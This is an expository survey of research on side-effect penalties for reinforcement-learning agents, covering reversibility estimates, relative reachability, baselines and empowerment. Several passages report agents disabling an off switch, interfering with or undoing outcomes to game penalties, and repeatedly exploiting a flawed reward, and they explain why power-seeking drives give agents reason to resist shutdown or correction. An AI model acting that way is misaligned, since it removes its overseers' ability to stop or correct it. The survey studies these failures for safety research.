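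The same method worked in Sokoban, a puzzle game where a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. The value of h rose sharply when the keeper pushed a box against a wall, which is often impossible to undo, and stayed level during ordinary moves.

Rahaman and colleagues also compared h with a known physical arrow of time. They simulated a particle that jiggles at random in a bowl-shaped energy landscape. Its free energy, which here combines its average potential energy with the entropy of its probability distribution, can only fall. They averaged h over many paths, reversed its sign, and stretched and shifted the resulting curve to fit the free energy. The two curves then matched closely, although two curves that both fall and then level off are easy to match this way. The comparison is good evidence that h changes at about the right pace, but not that h measures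 energy or entropy.

### Guessing which observation came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a model to predict which of two observations from the same recording came first, a task they call precedence estimation. In *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ferret illustrates it with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the model can order the two observations with certainty. A ball bounces back up, so either position is about equally likely to come first and the model can only guess.

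This is closely related to entropy production. Physicists can quantify how well anyone could tell the direction of time in a small system, as *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time* points out. In the molecule's first step, it switches from A to B in 40% of recordings and from B to A in 10%. A perfect model that sees one A and one B would assign probability 0.8 to A having come first. The logarithm of these 4-to-1 odds, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, is the term physicists identify with entropy flowing into the surroundings. At equilibrium, the two switches are equally common and the probability falls to 0.5.

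Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that precedence puts an upper limit on reversibility. Suppose an agent takes an action in state s and later returns to s with probability φ. In a randomly drawn pair consisting of s and the state that followed the action, s comes second with probability at least φ/2. So if s almost never comes second, the agent almost never returns to it.

That could still be because the agent never tried to return. To conclude that no agent could return, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the recorded agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ in every state. If there is a guaranteed way back to s in K steps, the agent will then take it by chance with probability at least ρᴷ, so s comes second with probability at least ρᴷ/2.

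This guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of steps needed to reverse an action grows. With four equally likely actions, ρ is 0.25. An action the agent can reverse in one step must score at least 0.125, in two steps at least 0.031, and in 17 steps only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In Sokoban, Grinsztajn and colleagues treat a step as irreversible when this score is below 0.1. With four actions, a score that low would rule out a return in one step but not in two.

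The model did much better in practice than the theory guarantees. Grinsztajn and colleagues report high accuracy in Sokoban, where undoing some pushes takes at least 17 moves. They trained on pairs no more than 15 steps apart, which is too short to include such a reversal, so the network probably generalised from easier cases.

Two methods use an estimate of how reversible an action is. Reversibility-Aware Exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action looks too hard to reverse, so the agent may still take it if the reward is high enough. Reversibility-Aware Control rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold, and the agent has to choose again until it picks an acceptable one.

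The penalty passed a version of the omelette test. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, but about half of all levels require at least one, for example because a target square is next to a wall. An agent with the penalty solved virtually all of 1,000 levels and did better than the same agent without it. It learned to avoid most irreversible pushes while still making the necessary ones.

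The veto did well in a world called Turf, where an agent has to reach a goal and permanently spoils any grass it steps on. Spoiling grass doesn't affect the reward. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent learned to reach the goal along a stone path without spoiling any grass, even during training. With a threshold above 0.4, the veto blocked every route to the goal.

In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A random agent with the veto kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, although the model had learned from recordings of random actions that lasted about 20 steps on average. Two standard learning algorithms without the veto reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. On a grid beside a cliff, a threshold of 0.1 kept a random agent alive for all 250 steps when there was no wind. When wind pushed the agent towards the cliff with probability 0.4, the agent survived only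 12.5 steps on average at that threshold and needed a threshold of 0.4 to survive all 250.

In every world but Turf, avoiding irreversible steps also helps the agent with its own task, because dropping the pole or falling off the cliff ends the attempt, and a stuck box can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Only Turf tests whether the method protects something the agent has no other reason to protect. The results on the windy cliff suggest that someone has to choose a new threshold for each world, and a designer who has forgotten about the grass can't check whether the threshold protects it.

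### Labelling steps by whether the agent returns

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility without a neural network. Each time the agent takes an action a in a state s, the program sets a deadline K steps later. If the agent is back in s by then, the label y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The program keeps a running estimate for each state and action:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Φ(s, a) + α · y

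In the experiments, α was 0.01, so each new label moved the estimate 1% of the way toward that label. If Φ(s, a) is 0.5, one return raises it to 0.505. The agent then receives a penalty of λ(1 − Φ(s, a)), where λ scales the penalty.

The method also includes a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than the agent expected. Sorstkins and colleagues tested the combination on two small grid worlds, with 100,000 episodes each. In CliffWalking, the agent has to walk along a cliff without falling off. In Taxi, it has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place, and picking up or dropping off anywhere else is illegal.

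| Agent | Falls per episode, CliffWalking | Reward, CliffWalking | Illegal actions per episode, Taxi | Reward, Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.033 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.069 | −567.1 |

The full method reduced falls and illegal actions by more than 99%, but all of the gain came from the rollback. The reversibility penalty alone made the agent slightly worse in both worlds. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to frequent resets and actions that leave the state unchanged. An agent that falls in CliffWalking loses 100 points and returns to the start, and one that attempts an illegal drop-off loses 10 points and the taxi stays where it was. Neither mistake destroys anything, so there is little reason to expect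 a measure of irreversibility to single them out.

The agent may not have learned much from the rollback either. In Taxi, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, close to the ordinary agent's 110.2 illegal actions. Apparently the agent kept trying about as many illegal actions, and the program kept undoing them. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback requires a way to restore the previous state, which a simulator has but a real system may not. If a real system could reliably undo damage, such as a household robot restoring a broken vase, it would have little need for a penalty on causing that damage.

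*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested the rollback method on a task where an agent has to navigate past a trap whose pull is stronger than the agent. As the trap grew, the rollback agent got permanently stuck more often, as did the other agents that had to learn without outside resets.

### The potter and the random agent

Rahaman and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. If the recordings show a workshop practicing kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery, vases are broken at the start and whole at the end, so the learned arrow of time points the wrong way.

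If every recording starts with one broken vase and ends with it repaired, and λ is 1, the simple formula gives h(broken) = −1 and h(whole) = 1. Breaking a vase then has an η of −2 and no penalty, while repairing one has an η of 2 and a penalty of 2β, so the limit would penalize the wrong action.

Rahaman and colleagues call such policies "demonic", after Maxwell's demon. In principle, averaging over all possible policies would solve the problem, since very few of them repair vases. That isn't feasible in most interesting worlds, so they use a single policy that acts at random. An agent acting at random is very unlikely to repair a vase, so the arrow it produces should reflect the world and not the agent's skill.

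But a random agent sees little of the world. If it presses keys at random for 128 steps, it is unlikely to find the command that opens a dam, so its recordings would contain no evidence that the command is irreversible. Rahaman and colleagues describe non-random data collection as "perhaps the most important issue we do not address" in their replies to reviewers, published as *ICLR Rebuttals*. They suggest letting an agent that explores more gather the data, then correcting the statistics to match what a random agent would have produced.

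Grinsztajn and colleagues make the same criticism of random policies and propose training the precedence model while the agent learns. This brings back the potter's problem in a milder form, because a model trained on an agent that always visits the kitchen before the bathroom may treat leaving the kitchen as irreversible. They reply that a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour, and they reward it for staying somewhat random. However, they too used recordings of a random agent in Sokoban and when testing the veto in Turf and Cartpole, so these results don't show that the approach works without a random agent.

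The return labels of Sorstkins and colleagues also depend on the agent's behaviour. An agent that walks straight to its goal never goes back, so every step it takes gets the label 0.

### Rarely undone and impossible to undo

A learned arrow of time also requires a world in which some changes are more common than their reverse. A billiard ball on a frictionless table is as likely to go from one state to another as to go back, so the learned function h is constant. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated car in a valley. With friction, h was highest where the car stood still at the bottom, while without friction it was nearly constant and about ten times smaller.

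The proposed answer is to assume that the world is dissipative, which is reasonable for a household. But the car with friction shows a different problem. It tends to come to rest at the bottom of the valley, so h represents this as the direction of time, even though the engine can set the car moving again. The model therefore doesn't distinguish changes that are rarely undone from changes that can't be undone.

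Rahaman and colleagues' simulated tomato garden is another example. Each plant loses 2% of its moisture per step unless the agent waters it, and dies when it has none left. The value of h rises as the plants dry out and falls when the agent waters them. A drying plant therefore looks like a partly broken vase, although watering can restore it until it dies. Similarly, an agent that moves books at random would put a sorted library out of order and practically never sort it again, so h could rise as it does with vases, even though a librarian could put the books back in an afternoon.

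Anything that steadily increases can cause this kind of error in the model. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the room with the vases, h tracked the clock, and every step received a positive η. The jumps for broken vases were still mostly visible, but a penalty based on this η would also penalize the agent for the passage of time. Detours would then add to the penalty, which gives the agent more reason to walk through a vase.

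The opposite mistake can occur when no recording connects two states, because h may give them the same value even though there is no way to get from one to the other. Rahaman and colleagues warn that an η of zero therefore doesn't prove that a change is reversible.

Each method offers a partial remedy. The h-potential is graded, so a change that the recorded agent sometimes undoes should count for less than one it never undoes. Grinsztajn and colleagues let the designer set the confidence threshold for flagging a step, and Sorstkins and colleagues let the designer increase K to give the agent more time to return. None of these remedies helps if the recorded agent could have undone the change but never did.

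Human labels can help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots that could ask for a reset when they seemed stuck. Their method asks a person whether states are reversible, but it needs few answers because every state before a recoverable one is also recoverable, and every state after an irrecoverable one is also irrecoverable. A person can find the point of no return by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining stretch, which takes about 17 questions for a recording of 100,000 steps. On two tasks in which a robot arm had to move objects without dropping them out of reach, robots trained this way needed 80 and 124 resets. Robots trained with the penalty of Grinsztajn and colleagues, which uses no labels, needed significantly more.

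Shaik and Venkataraman argue that the order of events can't reveal whether an agent is stuck. Once an object has fallen to the floor, each observation looks the same as the next, just as it would if the object were resting safely on the table. This is a serious problem for a monitor that must use such observations to decide whether to call for help. It matters less for a penalty or veto, which can act on the fall itself because the observations before and after it differ.

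Other methods determine recoverability by searching for a way back. A simulator saves the current state, runs recovery routines suited to the task, and then restores the saved state. This can find a way back that no recorded agent took, but it requires a simulator, and a failed search doesn't prove that no way back exists. The result also depends on whose abilities the search covers. An object on the floor beyond the robot arm's reach counts as irrecoverable, even if a person could pick it up.

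## Counting the states that can still be reached

With a map of an agent's world, a program can calculate whether a way back to an earlier state exists before any agent has found one. The map lists the possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. A shuffled library counts as recoverable on such a map because a robot that can move books can also sort them, even if no recorded robot ever did. Several researchers use maps like this to define an action's impact, which is larger the more possible states the action makes unreachable. This definition is close to Planck's irrecoverability, if "available" means available to the agent.

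### Keeping the way home open

Early work preserved the agent's ability to return to a single state, the one in which it started. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wanted to stop robots from wrecking themselves while learning. Standard learning algorithms try whatever they have tried least, which works only if the robot can recover from every mistake. A model helicopter can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time would get back to its home state with probability at least δ.

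The agent must also know the way back. In one of their examples, the agent has two maps that are equally likely to be correct. Both show a way home from a particular place, but in different directions. Going there is unsafe, even though a way home certainly exists, because no single plan works on both maps.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it never permits an unsafe policy but may rule out some safe ones.

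*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated agent on two policies, one for the task and a reset policy for putting everything back. Before each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and starts the reset. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. A simulated robot that pushes a puck eventually received the same reward as with ordinary learning, with half as many outside resets.

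These methods keep a robot in working order and save people the trouble of resetting it, but Krakovna and colleagues point out a flaw in using them to limit impact. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the starting state, and breaking ninety-nine more doesn't change that. A veto would prevent the first breakage, but the designer has to remove the veto for tasks like the omelette, which leaves no protection.

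### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues consider all states instead of only the home state. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y if it follows policy π, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y.

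A penalty that protects only the baseline state s′ₜ uses the deviation 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. Relative reachability is instead the average loss over all states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states in the model. The maximum means that only losses count, so an agent can't make up for closing off one state by opening up another.

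This formula gives a number even when neither of two states can turn into the other, the case where Lieb and Yngvason's construction of a single entropy failed. In a room with two vases, for example, the state with only the left vase broken deviates by 1/4 from the state with only the right vase broken, and vice versa. The formula can do this because it counts every state in the model equally, so the result depends on how the model divides the world into states.

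Suppose a room contains a vase and a lamp with an on-off switch. The vase is intact or broken, and the lamp is on, off or broken, which makes six states. Breaking the vase makes three of them unreachable, a loss of 1/2, and breaking the lamp makes four unreachable, a loss of 2/3. If a dimmer with ten settings replaces the switch, there are 22 states, and breaking the lamp makes 20 of them unreachable, a loss of 0.91, while the loss for the vase is still 1/2. The loss from breaking the lamp has increased only because the model describes the lamp in more detail.

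### What a hundred vases cost

Now suppose the room holds k vases, each intact or broken, and the agent can break any of them but mend none. The room has 2ᵏ possible states. Without discounting, all of them are reachable while every vase is intact. Each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so after j breakages the deviation from the intact room is

d = 1 − 2⁻ʲ

The penalty is therefore 1/2 for breaking one vase, 3/4 for two, 7/8 for three, and about 0.999 for ten, regardless of the total number of vases. Under the stepwise baseline described below, the agent receives a separate penalty as each vase breaks: 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on.

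Under relative reachability, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only twice the penalty for breaking one. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the h-potential rose by about the same amount for each vase broken.

This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against large disasters, because the same penalty scale covers vases and everything else that can break. In a model that includes the ten plastic ties around a parcel, a robot that cuts them incurs 99.9% of the largest possible penalty. If it then burns the house down, that adds at most β/1,024, where β is the weight of the penalty.

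A larger β doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, the omelette was worth 50, and the shortcut through the vase saved 2. If the omelette needs three eggs, the penalty for breaking them is 7β/8, so β must be below about 57 or the robot won't cook. Breaking the vase as well adds β/16, so β must be above 32 to protect the vase. Any value in between works. If the omelette needs four eggs, β must be below about 53 for the robot to cook and above 64 to protect the vase, so no value works. A penalty that counted broken objects would work for four eggs with any β between 2 and 12.5.

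If the measure used the logarithm of the number of reachable states, each broken vase would lower it by the same amount. Empowerment, another measure of an agent's options, uses this logarithm in simple worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and human feedback could set the weights.

### Choosing what to compare with

The effect of the penalty also depends on the baseline. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, penalizes the agent even for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, every state that includes the sushi is out of reach. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

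The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It avoids interference because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen.

However, this baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so with discounting, the agent receives a small penalty at every step after the rescue, because states with a broken vase take slightly longer to reach than they do in the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can end these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

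The stepwise inaction baseline, which comes from work on attainable utility, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt.

But a stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground the breakage is part of the baseline. The program therefore has to simulate the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state that waiting would have produced. In both simulations the agent does nothing further. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such a simulation misjudges any action that needs a follow-up. For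 instance, a robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing in the simulation, because it does nothing after the jump.

### Sushi, vases, boxes and an off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines and measures in small grid worlds. The sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt test for interference and offsetting. In a third grid world, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

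The agent learned over 10,000 attempts in each world, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Each world has a performance score that the agent can't observe. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it interfered, offset its work or trapped the box. In the table, "safe" means the agent avoided the fault.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
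|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | Unreachability | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | 0 | Safe | Near 1 |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Near 1 | 0 with discounting, safe without | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Near 1 | 0 with discounting, safe without | Near 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Near 1 | Safe | 0 |
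| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Near 1 | Safe | Near 1 |

Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline because it gives both pushes the maximum penalty. It passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The belt keeps moving whatever the agent does, so the starting state can't be restored and the penalty never changes. Relative reachability passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline, and with the inaction baseline if there was no discounting.

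An agent without any penalty already did well in two of the worlds, so those two mainly test whether a penalty introduces a new fault. Only the world with the box tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who has forgotten about the box would not have that score. The results therefore show that a suitable β exists in these worlds, but not that the designer would find it.

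In a fourth world, an off switch ends the attempt before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the starting-state baseline, the agent never disabled it. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled it if the penalty counted only losses of reachability, as the formula above does, but not if it also counted gains. This is probably because an agent that does nothing is shut off, so an agent that stays on loses no reachability by comparison. Counting gains removes the problem, but it also discourages the agent from making improvements.

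### Side effects as lost future tasks

The formula for relative reachability was a plausible guess, as Krakovna later acknowledged. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) tries to derive it from why side effects matter. A broken vase, for example, matters only because someone may later want to put flowers in it.

Their agent therefore receives an extra reward for remaining able to do a later task it doesn't know yet. Each possible task i is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent needs Nᵢ steps to get there from its present state, the task is worth E[γ^Nᵢ]. The extra reward is the average of these values over all tasks, multiplied by a weight β.

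On its own, this reward leads to interference, because the agent has a reason to save the sushi for later. The paper's formal definition of interference sets the task reward to zero, so that the agent has nothing to do. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

This incentive can be strong. In one example, the world permanently changes from a state x₀ to a state x₁ unless the agent prevents it. If γ is 0.99, the agent gains by preventing the change unless x₁ is at least a hundred times as likely as x₀ to be the later task's goal.

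Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent to remove the incentive. This agent follows the baseline policy from the start and then attempts the same later task as the real agent. The real agent earns the reward for that task only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. If the real agent has saved the sushi but the customer has eaten it in the reference agent's world, the reference agent never completes a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing from saving it.

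The paper proves that this removes the interference incentive in deterministic worlds, where chance plays no part. In such worlds the method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. This equivalence is some evidence that the original formula was a reasonable choice, but it also means that each broken vase still halves the number of later tasks that are possible. After ten broken vases, only one task in 1,024 is still possible.

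The halving is easier to explain in terms of tasks. Each task specifies the condition of everything in the room, so half the tasks require any given vase to be intact and half require it to be broken. But someone who wants to put flowers in one vase doesn't care about the rest. If there were instead one task for each of the k vases, and each task needed only its own vase, every breakage would make 1/k of the tasks impossible. The total loss would then be proportional to the number of vases broken, but someone would have to decide which tasks to include.

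The method isn't guaranteed to work in a world with chance events. Suppose a person comes into the room with probability 0.1 and knocks over a vase. The agent should let this happen if the person comes, and leave the vase alone if nobody does. So the comparison has to use what would have happened on this particular occasion, not an average over all occasions. A simulator can replay an occasion with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

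They tested the method in the sushi and box worlds, a world with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes on the way. The table shows the average number of faults per attempt. "Return to start" is a reward for keeping the starting state reachable.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
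| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks without baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coin puzzles resemble the omelette because picking up a coin is irreversible. The agent with the return-to-start reward therefore lost that reward by collecting coins, and then trapped every box. The future-task agent went around the boxes. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β more realistically than in 2018, taking the largest value at which the agent still completed its task. A designer could do that without knowing about the boxes. But their new tests left out the off switch, although in the earlier tests a penalty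 on losses with the inaction baseline had led the agent to disable it.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a similar trade-off from different assumptions. The agent starts with an imperfect goal, and at each step its designer reveals the true one with probability p. The best policy until then balances the reward the agent expects now against its ability to pursue whatever goal the designer reveals. The future-task method is approximately a special case in which the true goal is equally likely to be any single state. Here β depends on p, so the agent should be more careful if its designer is likely to correct it soon. Turner and colleagues also warn that the agent might prevent the correction if doing so helps it achieve its present goal.

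*Be Considerate* (2021) criticises such methods for protecting only the agent's own future abilities. For example, a robot that locks a cabinet and keeps the key can still reach every state in which the cabinet is open, but the owner no longer can. The paper adds the future welfare and abilities of others to the agent's reward.

### The open door

The 2020 paper also reverses the earlier advice about baselines. Suppose the agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation where the agent then does nothing. The agent receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Under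 the inaction baseline, the door stays closed and the vase stays intact, so the agent can reduce its penalty by closing the door.

Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. Krakovna and colleagues now recommend the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent undesirable offsetting. If the agent earns a reward for every step the rescued vase is intact, it won't put the vase back on the belt. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna said the reward in the vase test was badly designed. In the test's first version, the agent kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again.

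Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects afterwards. Many tasks have no moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning a reward after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant over time, as Krakovna said on AXRP. After an agent has worked for a year, the world has little in common with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna considered resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes part of its task, but called this ad hoc.

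### Beyond grid worlds

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A room with only 30 objects, each intact or broken, has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that the exact method wouldn't work in anything more complex than a grid world, and suggested using a set of representative states instead. They also defined a version that gives partial credit for getting close to a state, but someone has to choose how to measure that distance.

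In 2020 they replaced the table of pairs with a neural network that estimates how easily the agent can get from any starting state to any goal. It learned from random samples of goals the agent had already encountered. This made the puzzle with three boxes feasible, but the agent still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

The 2018 experiments also used a perfect simulator to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the 2020 experiments, the agent estimated this from times when it had done nothing, and otherwise assumed that the world would stay as it was. The results were similar, although little happens in these worlds while the agent waits.

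"Doing nothing" is harder to define outside a grid world. An agent that does nothing while driving on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that with the stepwise baseline, a crash is therefore always the default, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road might be a better default, but that has to be defined separately for each task. In the 2020 paper, they argue that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default and needn't be safe, since an agent doesn't cause outcomes that would have happened anyway. This argument is reasonable for a bystander, but not for an agent that is already driving.

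The sneeze problem also applies here. Lindner and colleagues argue that it leaves the agent either unable to act or under a penalty too weak to protect anything. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences more accurately. Measuring reachability should help a little, because one day's weather rarely makes different weather unreachable later. But if a storm fells a tree in the actual world and not in the baseline, the difference is permanent. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual histories, which would average out the storms. However, the example of the person who sometimes knocks over a vase requires a comparison with one particular history. Nobody has shown how to handle both cases.

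Most work on scaling since then has used attainable utility instead of reachability. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, by tracking the agent's ability to pursue a single automatically generated goal. On the one task where cells appear at random, the resulting agent caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned slightly more reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also builds on attainable utility and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

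In 2021, Krakovna said that researchers had yet to run even basic tests in realistic settings, such as a simulated room with vases to walk around. Osogami (2025) writes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that impact measures, including relative reachability, are still limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the world. Osogami proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own, since the agent's actions are much easier to observe than everything they affect.

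## Measuring how much control is left

Relative reachability gives almost no weight to the tenth broken vase, whereas a logarithmic measure would give it as much weight as the first. Empowerment, a logarithmic measure from research on artificial life, quantifies how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. It works in worlds with chance events, and a designer can apply it to people as well as machines.

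### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a drive that would suit any animal or robot, so that nobody has to design a new goal for each task. They noticed that many things worth having increase what their owner can do. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They therefore define empowerment as

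E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's next n actions, and S′ is what it senses after the last of them. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that seeing S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. Engineers use the same formula for channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry.

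In an environment without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of nine cells has an empowerment of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If someone locks a door so that the robot can reach only four cells, its empowerment falls by 1.17 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The figure is lower when actions have partly random effects. Suppose one button should turn a lamp on and another should turn it off, but each does the opposite one time in ten. The person at the buttons then has 0.53 bits of control instead of 1. If someone disconnects the buttons and the lamp flickers at random, they have 0 bits.

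The probabilities that give the maximum are used only to score a situation. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that even an agent driven by empowerment does not choose its actions according to these probabilities.

In a room with a hundred vases that the agent can break but not mend, the agent has 100 bits of control if it has time to break them all, and each breakage removes one bit. Unlike relative reachability, this measure counts every breakage equally here, but the result depends on the time horizon. In a single step the agent can break any one vase or none, which gives it log₂ 101 bits. The first breakage then removes 0.014 bits and the last removes a whole bit.

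Empowerment also treats temporary and permanent losses alike. On an open floor, a robot that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions can reach 13 cells within two steps. From a corner, it can reach only six. Walking into the corner therefore lowers its empowerment by 1.1 bits, slightly more than breaking a vase does in the long-horizon example, even though the robot can walk straight out again.

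The sneeze problem takes a new form here. If S′ were the exact position of every molecule, any two sequences of actions would leave the air in different states, and an agent locked in a cell would get the maximum score for waving its arms. Someone has to choose which differences count. Klyubin and colleagues count what the agent's own sensors register, so turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right only if the agent can feel or see its hands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that specifies which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. Takahashi and Hayashi divide empowerment by energy use, so the choice also affects their figure in bits per joule.

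### The agent's options and other people's

An agent can use a measure of options as its own goal. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer propose a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures:

F = T ∇S(X, τ)

S(X, τ) is the entropy of all the paths the system might follow from state X during the next τ seconds. ∇S points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In simulations that specified no task, a particle in a box moved to the middle, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, and a disc used a second disc as a tool to get a third out of a narrow tube.

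An agent can raise this entropy while dissipating very little heat. The entropy includes variety that comes from chance, while empowerment includes only the variety that the agent's actions account for.

Both drives can reward gaining power. A robot shut in four cells gains 1.17 bits by getting the key to the other five, no matter who locked the door or why. Klyubin and colleagues' examples suggest that money and status help too. If someone switches the robot off, its actions have only one outcome and its empowerment is zero, so it has a reason to disable the switch beforehand.

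Turning the drive into a penalty on losses doesn't solve this. The penalty discourages the robot from giving up power it already has, including power its owner wants back, and doesn't limit how much more it acquires. If the robot takes the only key from a person who uses the same nine cells, the person's power drops to 2 bits, while the robot's stays at 3.17 and it incurs no penalty.

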